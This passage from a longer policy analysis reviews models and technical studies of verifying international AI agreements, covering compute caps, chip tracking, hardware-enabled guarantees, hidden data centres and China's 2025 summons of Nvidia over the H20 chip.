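Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total that the two sides save by having a deal, and therefore the most that one side can offer the other for complying. G is how much better off a cheat would be with the new weapon than after being caught and punished. The discount factor δ, just below 1, makes future gains count slightly less. The left-hand side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is its expected profit from cheating.

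Suppose, again for illustration, that δ is 0.99, λ is 0.2, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 40. Monitoring must then detect at least 62% of unfinished attempts in each period. If G is only 20, 12% is enough. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on it changes the balance of power less.

Under the formula, a demonstrated danger might also make monitoring more acceptable. If an accident convinced governments that a forbidden AI system would threaten the state that built it, G would fall and looser monitoring would be enough. If the event mainly showed the system's military power, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb, G would rise and the agreement would need more intrusive checks. Anyone predicting that a "warning shot" would bring consent should therefore specify what kind of warning they mean.

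Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring exposed nothing of military value, rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because in theory they could monitor so closely that a cheat would gain no more than it would in an open race. The only obstacle is therefore exposure, which depends on how many places inspectors must visit and what else they would find there. Plants that produce bomb material are few, large and slow. But a state could turn that material into weapons at any of many military bases, under cover of ordinary explosives testing, so banning this step would require far more intrusive inspection than banning production of the material.

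They test the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors would have had to search his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even though he had no such weapons left. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Limiting those would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

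The best evidence here is what officials wrote at the time. A 1951 CIA report, for example, weighed the chance of catching Soviet concealment against the American secrets that inspectors might uncover. The theory is less useful for prediction, because severity depends partly on what leaders believe. Between the two rounds of INF talks, the Americans narrowed their inspection proposal, but Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger, deciding that their military objected more to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A forecaster who studied only the missile factories would have missed this change, and one who studies only Chinese data centres could make the same mistake.

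### Technologies in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" does not explain why states succeed in limiting some technologies and fail to limit others. Vaynman and Volpe instead rate technologies on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert the civilian version. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is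 high, an inspector who comes to check one thing can learn about many others. Nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of a country's forces and industry, which helps explain why many states accept inspectors there.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Episodes studied | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | The best prospects for agreement | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
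| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Agreements with little or no inspection | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Agreements with intrusive inspection | Nuclear material |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | Cyber weapons |

To test this, they listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes. They graded each episode as high or low on both scales, then looked for agreements, failed negotiations and signs that officials had worried about detection or disclosure. This is a better sample than one drawn only from successful treaties, because it includes failures.

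In the dead zone they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The best-documented failure they found there is the effort to ban anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Any spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much. The theory predicts this, but the administration was also pursuing missile defences in space, so verification may not have been its only reason for refusing.

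The two studies explain SALT I differently. Coe and Vaynman think it succeeded in 1972, after a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964, because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise changes in the missiles, which in 1964 used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet space rockets but by the early 1970s were in hardened silos and looked quite different from the outside. If better satellites were decisive, better sensors might one day make an agreement on compute possible. The precedent is less encouraging if missiles first had to become unlike space rockets, because companies and armed forces can use the same AI chips.

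Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, and that states will not show each other code that so many of their weapons and products depend on. But they did not test their theory on anything like AI. They excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely improve other weapons. The exclusion was reasonable because states have seen little benefit in limiting such things, so counting the absence of treaties would have inflated the apparent support for the theory. But it makes their conclusion about AI an extrapolation, and applying that conclusion to AI chips extrapolates further.

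They suggest that governments should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, and accept that they will often discover a violation only after the damage is done. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is a rule of this kind.

### Non-proliferation, verification or monopoly

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three arrangements that governments might negotiate for AI. Under non-proliferation, the leading powers would keep advanced AI, deny it to everyone else and agree on norms for its use. Under verified limits, they would restrict their own development, for instance by capping training runs, and check each other's compliance. Under an international monopoly, a single body would control the most advanced AI. Its inspectors would have to check that nobody else had enough chips to build it, but would not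 have to judge the purpose of each training run. Monitoring could then be less invasive, though governments might have to give up more sovereignty.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible, but in their conclusion they call non-proliferation the most feasible. They most likely think non-proliferation would be the easiest to set up but do not know whether it would work. They say it would not be enough if the powers inside the club kept taking risks to get ahead of each other.

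They consider non-proliferation feasible largely because it spares the great powers from invasive inspection, so their preference for it implies pessimism about monitoring. Its feasibility also depends on who belongs to the club. They imagine both the United States and China as members, but one of their examples of non-proliferation is American export controls on chips, which are meant to keep China out. China might help run a club it belonged to, but it has good reason to undermine controls aimed at excluding it.

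They argue from history that no major powers have clearly agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They discount the Biological Weapons Convention because nuclear weapons could do the same job better. But they overstate the case in an appendix, which lists START I, New START and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe as relying on national technical means alone, when all three provided for on-site inspections. The error does not refute their claim, since these treaties mainly limited the number of existing weapons, not the development of new ones. A cap on chips would also limit numbers, though, so the treaties are a closer precedent for compute than the appendix suggests.

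Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that near-parity might help states sign an agreement but later tempt them to break it. They think verified limits would be easiest to introduce before any country pulls far ahead, because it is hard to compensate a leader for giving up its lead. But a cap introduced then could hold several rivals just short of a major advance, where a little cheating might put one of them in front.

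### Counting chips and judging their use

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic mostly about software, but inspectors can count chips without reading any code. How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on what it forbids. A ban on training military AI would fall in the dead zone, because the same chips can train a targeting system or a customer-service chatbot. A cap on the number of chips, or on the size of any training run, would apply whatever the purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such caps to catch violations more reliably than rules that separate good uses from bad. Developers could still evade a cap on training runs by computing more slowly or across several sites, and better algorithms would steadily reduce the computing power they need.

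A flat cap also has an economic cost. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check because nobody would have had to tell civilian lorries from army ones. But civilians would have lost their vehicles too. They concede that their model does not cover bargains of this kind. A compute cap would be one, and each government's willingness to accept it would depend partly on how much commercial AI it was prepared to give up.

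Exposure also remains a problem under the cap. A single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry, and inspectors who count its racks also see its layout and security. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the danger should be smaller in the United States, where civilian firms own most of the sites and the press reports on them, than in a more closed state such as China. But American companies have valuable trade secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe count industrial espionage as a separate harm.

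An agreement can limit exposure by keeping inspectors out of the most sensitive places. The nuclear agreement between Iran and the great powers provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where weapons work had reportedly taken place. Coe and Vaynman defend this as perhaps the most transparency that Iran could safely accept. The equivalent for AI would open commercial data centres to inspectors and leave military ones closed, but a state that wanted to cheat could then put its forbidden chips in the military ones.

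Another reply to the pessimists is that engineers could weaken the trade-off. At the INF Treaty's monitored factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. If a similar device could show that a data centre was within a cap without revealing anything else, the exposure losses in the worked example would shrink, and the severe case might become the mild one. Emery-Xu and colleagues see promise in cryptographic methods of this kind, but note that each side would have to know how the device worked before trusting it, and that this knowledge would also help anyone who wanted to tamper with it.

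An international inspectorate might help too, if it reported only whether a state was complying. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the United States reportedly used the UN inspection teams for its own spying. China, which wants the UN to lead on AI, would have reason to ask how a new inspectorate would prevent such spying.

### What the models leave out

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics little independent weight. In their view, hawks block agreements because the trade-off between transparency and security keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy them, and better monitoring would win them over. The test-ban talks fit this view poorly, since officials within one administration disagreed about how much monitoring was enough. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues in her 2026 book that the uncertainty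 caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise to power is a clear example.

Both models also treat the state as a single decision-maker, but a compute agreement would send inspectors into buildings that the American government mostly does not own. The owners would bear much of the disruption and the risk to trade secrets, and they could lobby against an agreement that the president wanted. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an advantage in private ownership, because governments can fine companies and enforce laws against them more easily than they can bind each other. They doubt that the advantage will last, since states are likely to become more directly involved in AI as it becomes more powerful.

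Coe and Vaynman also assume that each side knows how much the other would lose from exposure, but their own account of Iraq contradicts this. American officials mostly did not realise how much Saddam feared for his safety, and took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. Washington could misread a Chinese refusal to open data centres in the same way. The model also leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. If a meter misclassified a large weather simulation as a forbidden training run, it could set off a dispute between two governments that were both complying.

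Asking for talks can put a state at a disadvantage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can secure compliance by offering concessions on other matters, but the model leaves out the risk of looking too eager. Supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow do face that risk, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, because the other side may respond to eagerness by demanding something in an unrelated dispute. Beijing could answer an American request for compute monitoring by asking for looser chip controls, and officials in Washington who expected that might never make the request.

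## The 2025 technical studies of AI treaty verification

Vaynman and Volpe doubted that states would show each other the code that so many of their weapons and products depend on. Harack, Trager and colleagues replied in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that such forecasts had overlooked ways to check a computation without reading it. If those methods work, a government could accept monitoring and still keep most of its secrets, which would greatly weaken the main objection in the political science models.

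Two other technical studies appeared at about the same time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check compliance. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, also wrote the 2023 nuclear study and was by then at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. The report is dated November 2024 and came out as a preprint in June 2025.

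All three groups are optimistic about the engineering, given time and effort. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also contributed to the Oxford report. None of the groups set out to predict whether the United States, China or Russia would consent, but each makes assumptions about it.

### Checking a computation without reading it

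Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese company kept forbidden data out of a training run. Equipment in the Chinese data centre computes a short string, called a commitment, from the code, the data and the resulting model. The United States receives the string but cannot reconstruct the files from it. Later the company loads the files into a neutral data centre, which the two governments have built and guard together, and a computer there computes the string again. If anyone has altered the files, the strings will not match. If they do match, the computer runs American tests on the files and releases only the result, so the United States never sees the files and can keep its tests secret from China.

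Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the results. They think this method could spread quickly, since leading AI chips already have the feature. The other method adds new devices to a data centre's network equipment to record commitments for all the traffic. Baker and colleagues trust confidential computing much less. They expect that attackers could hack current versions, and they note that lone researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies.

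Under either method, governments would still have to let each other inspect the hardware and then watch it continuously for tampering. They would also run a new kind of risk, because a flaw in the neutral data centre could expose the files themselves to a rival. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would notice little beyond the layout and the equipment. The expected loss from exposure might fall while the worst case got worse, and a cautious defence ministry may care more about the latter.

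Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could use a data centre built into containers. Both sides would inspect it and fit it with monitoring equipment, and its owner could then move it to an undisclosed place. This would answer the old fear that an inventory could also serve as a target list, but they say the idea still needs research.

### What governments could verify, and how soon

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and estimate which ones states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

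| Family | Example | Verifiable now? | After five years' effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Supplying AI chips to another state | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
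| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a computing emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues draw three main conclusions. First, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years. Second, detailed rules for weapons and other mobile devices face technical and political barriers that may prevent agreement. Third, research and policy can improve the prospects now by lowering costs and easing security concerns. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions would probably fall in the area where they see the least hope of verification.

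The studies' estimates of preparation time vary with the equipment. Engineers might design and deploy monitoring devices that sit outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. Full-scale verification of data-centre rules would first need at least a year, and perhaps a few years, of serious implementation work.

To make their conclusions robust, Harack and colleagues adopt four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can split a training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve so fast that a given number of chips can do much more. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work. All four assumptions make checking harder, but none covers a government declining to take part. Harack and colleagues concede that without political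 will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

They are hopeful about bargaining because negotiators can adjust many terms, such as which stages of AI development to cover, how much certainty to demand and where to put the equipment. They think some combination is likely to suit every state. That is plausible if an acceptable combination exists. But in the severe case of the previous section's worked example, the state rejected every arrangement offered, and more options would have helped only if one of them revealed less.

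### Six layers, and what each asks of the monitored state

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, asking them to point out errors and answer technical questions. The interviews therefore provide evidence about engineering but little about what governments would tolerate. The table lists the six layers and adds what each would require of the inspected state.

| Layer | How it would work | What the monitored state must allow | Main weakness |
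|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Use of chips whose features its rival trusts | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Jointly vetted devices in its data centres | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar tools estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Sensors in its data centres and access to samples | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
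| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Regular contact between its staff and the verifiers | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to staff | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Nothing | Uncertain results, which third parties cannot easily check |

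Only intelligence work clearly needs no consent from the state being monitored. Outsiders could run a whistleblower programme without that state's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues think the programme would then lack important features, such as regular meetings with staff.

A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues value the overlap as protection against failure and cheating. It could also give negotiators some flexibility, because a state that refused network taps might accept power meters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of three layers has a 40% chance of missing a violation and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three would miss it is 6.4%. If the state refused one layer, that chance would rise to 16%, and if it refused two, to 40%.

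The failures would often be related. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The layers also support one another, since tampering with a chip takes accomplices, who may reveal it. A state could therefore do more damage by refusing two well-chosen layers than a calculation that treats failures as independent would predict, and its rival would have reason to suspect that this was deliberate.

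The verification layers that need the least new technology may also be among the hardest to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes could offer financial rewards and confidential meetings with verifiers. A government that agreed to this would be letting outsiders pay its engineers to report on it, which Beijing, and perhaps Washington too, might find more offensive than having power meters installed. Whistleblowing also depends on large teams. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with Gemini, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams.

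### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart judge that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods in their report require years of research first. Inspectors would make up for the missing technology, as the report's estimates for locating AI chips illustrate.

| Method | Estimated time | Access needed |
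|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Less than a year | Declarations by data-centre operators |
| Inspections and security cameras | Technically feasible now | Entry to data centres |
| Location device added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, about a year to make and fit | Temporary access to the chips |
| Secure location reporting in new chips | At least two years to develop, over a year before such chips dominate | No visits to the chips |

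In the low-technology version, each government first declares its data centres and chips. Inspectors check a random sample, and cameras watch the rest between visits. Owners might move their chips to a small number of sites to make monitoring easier. Scher and Thiergart say the access required would make all this politically difficult. They cite nuclear treaties as a precedent for such close monitoring, but even the INF Treaty put permanent monitors at only one missile plant on each side. Cameras in every large data centre would be closer to what the IAEA does in states without nuclear weapons.

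Physical access solves an engineering problem but creates a diplomatic one, and it is only a partial substitute because a visitor can count chips but cannot see what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart's more promising idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, might have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but would not need to see any code.

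Another of their suggestions could make consent less likely. They note that export controls simplify verification by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, and Baker and colleagues also list such controls as a way to keep chips in cooperative states. But China is the main target of the existing American controls, and it would be hard to persuade Beijing that a monitoring system was fair if it worked best when China had few chips.

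### Whether verification is necessary, and whether it is enough

All three groups think better verification would make an agreement more likely. This could mean that states will not sign without verification, or that verification would be enough to get them to sign. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

Harack and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that verification is necessary for agreement, because states did not agree to the convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. Negotiators finished it in 1992, just after the Cold War ended, so political change could also explain the timing. States had earlier accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspection system. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Verification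 therefore seems necessary mainly when a state fears what a hidden violation could do. States would probably fear hidden violations of a cap on training advanced AI, but they may not fear violations of a general promise about human control.

None of the three groups claims that verification is sufficient for an agreement, and past arms control suggests it is not. China refused to join nuclear arms talks in 2019 because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, an objection that better inspection could not have resolved.

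Harack and colleagues explain the value of verification with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Let R be what a state gains each year from mutual restraint, P what it gains if both race, and T what it gains by cheating while its rival complies. If the rival takes L years to detect cheating and then abandons the agreement for good, the state will comply as long as

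δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ is the weight it gives to next year relative to this one. Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and δ is 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0.5, and the agreement survives if detection takes three years but not if it takes four. Faster verification can clearly rescue a deal here.

If the state expects to win the race, P is 4 and it prefers racing to mutual restraint. The right-hand side becomes 2, but the left-hand side can never exceed 1, so the state would not join the agreement even with instant detection.

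How useful the 2025 studies are for predicting consent depends heavily on whether countries are racing because they fear falling behind or because they want to win. Baker and colleagues lean towards fear. They cite American lobbyists who argued that strict safety rules would hand the country's lead to China, a fear that mutual verification could reduce. Trump's remark that whoever wins in AI "wins" sounds more like a desire to win. Near-parity would help secure consent by making each side less confident of victory.

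Verification might still raise the odds of an agreement, but the historical evidence is thin. Harack and colleagues say that new ways to verify missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible, and Scher and Thiergart say that verification has acted as a catalyst for agreements before. Both papers cite the same work by Toivanen. Gorbachev's rise is an obvious alternative explanation for the treaty, though the new verification methods could have mattered too.

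### Whether political will can come later

Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, "similar to the U.S. response to 9/11, but globally". Baker and colleagues suggest that this will could come from a terrorist attack that used AI, a near miss, or experiments that clearly demonstrated a severe threat. They cite the aftermath of 9/11 and the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that such shocks can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

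Neither precedent closely resembles compute monitoring. After 9/11, the UN Security Council ordered states to cut off terrorist funding, which they did through their own laws, without opening sensitive sites to a rival's inspectors. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a nuclear test ban that needed no inspectors.

The test ban also shows how quickly such an opportunity can lead to a treaty. The parties signed it within ten months of the crisis, less time than Harack and colleagues think full-scale AI verification would take to set up. Leaders who wanted an AI agreement that fast would have to rely on the verification methods already available. By the 2025 estimates, these would mostly be inspectors, cameras, interviews and whistleblowers, so governments would have to consent to some of the most intrusive measures at short notice.

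Some preparation does not require a political breakthrough. Engineers can design devices and invite experts to attack them. A government can also keep its AI data centres away from military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend, so that later inspections would reveal less. But vetting devices jointly or building a neutral data centre would require two rival governments to cooperate.

Funding is a similar limit. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in philanthropic grants in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 philanthropic programme on chip-based mechanisms. Donors can pay for prototypes, but replacing four million advanced chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion, which only governments or the largest companies could pay.

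### Hidden chips and the 2026 taxonomy

Delay also lets the stock of untracked chips grow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight proposals, including all three 2025 studies, by purpose. Some prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, some bring newly made chips under monitoring, and some find chips that a state has hidden. The proposals concentrate on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as treaty limits get stricter.

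The table combines their account of what reveals a site with rough arithmetic. The last two columns assume chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The proposals that would ban large training runs outright set the threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.

| Chips in the hidden site | Power | What might give it away | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
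|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant unusually big for the building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 800 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of detection at about 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide the site. The figure rests mainly on one test, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state actively hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out 10,000 to 100,000 hidden chips. Hiding 10,000 chips would take years to do much harm under a ban at 10^27 operations,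 but could break the treaty in a month under a ban at 10^25.

Satellites cannot reliably find every site the 2025 proposals would cover. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for months, which includes sites too small to detect reliably from orbit. They would find these by other methods, such as whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory. A treaty text later drafted at MIRI would monitor groups as small as 16 H100 chips. All three 2025 studies also include challenge inspections, which could help only if inspectors knew where to look and the host let them in.

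The 2026 paper adds little evidence on whether the great powers would accept monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on chips would increase political will, because permitted work could continue and monitoring would cost less. The argument is reasonable, but they do not test it. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which they acknowledge may become obstacles before the technical limits do, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other.

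The analysis by Baker and colleagues suggests that governments would have to keep consenting as the demands of monitoring grew. As algorithms improve, developers will need less compute to build a dangerous system, so the treaty limit must fall to keep covering it. A government that had agreed to open a few dozen huge data centres might later be asked to open thousands of ordinary ones. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could work indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences, which might let the parties limit monitoring to the largest sites.

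## Chip-level monitoring and China's objection to tracked chips

The United States and China have already quarrelled over chips that report their location, a simpler kind of monitoring than network taps or neutral data centres, which governments have barely begun to discuss. The quarrel is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether China would accept monitoring built into chips, though an imperfect one because nobody was offering China an agreement.

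### What the chip would report

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip and returns the signed number, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and is probably much closer, because cables and equipment slow the signal.

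This method can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one, because a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from a bad connection. It also fails if someone copies the key and uses it to reply from the permitted location. But rebuilding.tech's *conditional export controls on ai chips* says the method could use functions that advanced chips already have, so it needs little new engineering.

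Hardware-enabled guarantees would go much further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in and out. Many such devices could combine their records and sign a statement that a training run had stayed under a limit, without giving the exact figure. If anyone forced the enclosure open, the device would wipe its keys and might destroy the chip. The device might also need a software update about every three months, and would disable the chip without one.

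What a government would be consenting to depends heavily on how the parties set up the device.

| Setting | What the device does | What the chip owner's government accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows that the chip is within some distance of a server | Outsiders know roughly where the chip is |
| Verification | Signs statements about the chip's work when the owner asks it to | Outsiders may retaliate if the statements stop |
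| Shared rules | Blocks forbidden work, under rules that several states have signed | It cannot change the rules alone or leave quickly |
| Operating licence | Stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing a licence | Whoever issues the licences can switch the chip off |

### Whether rivals could trust the same device

American think tanks have argued since 2024 that such features need not threaten a chip's owner. That January, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) wrote that governing AI through chips requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because users would make claims about their own work and others would verify them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) collaborated on the report, and its *Secure, Governable Chips* lists the report's recommendations to the White House and the US Commerce Department. That December, CNAS released a working paper on using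 hardware features to enforce export controls, which shares an author with the January report. A Chinese official who read both could reasonably doubt that the features would stay as harmless as the first report described.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the most detailed account of how mutually suspicious blocs might come to trust the same device. They take the fear of back doors seriously, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Adapting a commercial chip would be quickest, but they doubt it would be secure enough, and they expect that very suspicious states might insist on designing a new device together.

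If the blocs could not work together even on that, each could supply its own security processor. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or several nested ones from different makers. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, but they rule this out for the guarantee processor because a deliberate flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

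A trusted design is not enough if the factory can alter it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices in detail. By the same arithmetic as in Baker's nuclear study, if 1,000 devices have been doctored, testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If only 100 have been doctored, the chance is about 10%, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie therefore add cameras, background checks on staff and a resident representative of each bloc at the production sites, as well as random inspections of the devices in use. Chip-level monitoring that rivals could trust would still require foreign inspectors, including in chip factories.

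They also use a simple model to ask when a state would join. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the present balance of power through an agreement is worth 1. Let d be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the state's chance of winning if it does not. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. The state prefers the agreement if

W(1 − d)p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, a state prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74%. They say that even a leader with an 80% chance might join on plausible values, but with W at 1.5 it would do so only if d, the risk of catastrophe, were at least about 17%. With d at 10%, the rival with the other 20% would value the race at only 0.27 and should be eager to sign.

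In this model the reluctant party is the leading country, presumably the United States, although most of the debate is about China. The model assumes that the devices work as promised, which a Chinese security official would question. It also treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie admit that this can make racing look less attractive than it is. They think anything like their proposal is unlikely unless major governments become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

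In the scenario Petrie and colleagues sketch, commercial demand for security and American export controls would drive the early versions of the hardware, and Washington might require them in sensitive data centres in certain countries. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, the major powers would rely on the same hardware for an agreement while an international body developed something better. This would save years of work, but China would have to trust, at least for a time, equipment that began as a tool of American export policy. The report is dated April 2025, and three months later China showed how it might react.

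### The H20 summons

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. Washington restricted it anyway in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. Between those decisions, Senator Tom Cotton and others introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. Representative Bill Foster said many existing chips already had the technology for such checks, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* ("Nvidia's H20 AI chip under close scrutiny"), a report on the Vietnamese site dientuungdung.vn.

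On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and submit documents. Its statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), referred to the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking, location and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The quoted passages contain no technical finding about the H20.

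Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, then advised people to avoid the H20. Dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* ("Nvidia rejects China's security accusations") reports that the account repeated the claim about remote shutdown and complained that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. Nvidia replied that cybersecurity was critically important to it and that its chips had no back doors.

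The regulator may well have been sincerely worried, since an American bill had just proposed tracking and one of its supporters had said that the technology was already in the chips. But a warning about Nvidia also helps Chinese chipmakers, and what Beijing did next suggests that this benefit mattered a great deal.

### Chinese purchases and the American bills in late 2026

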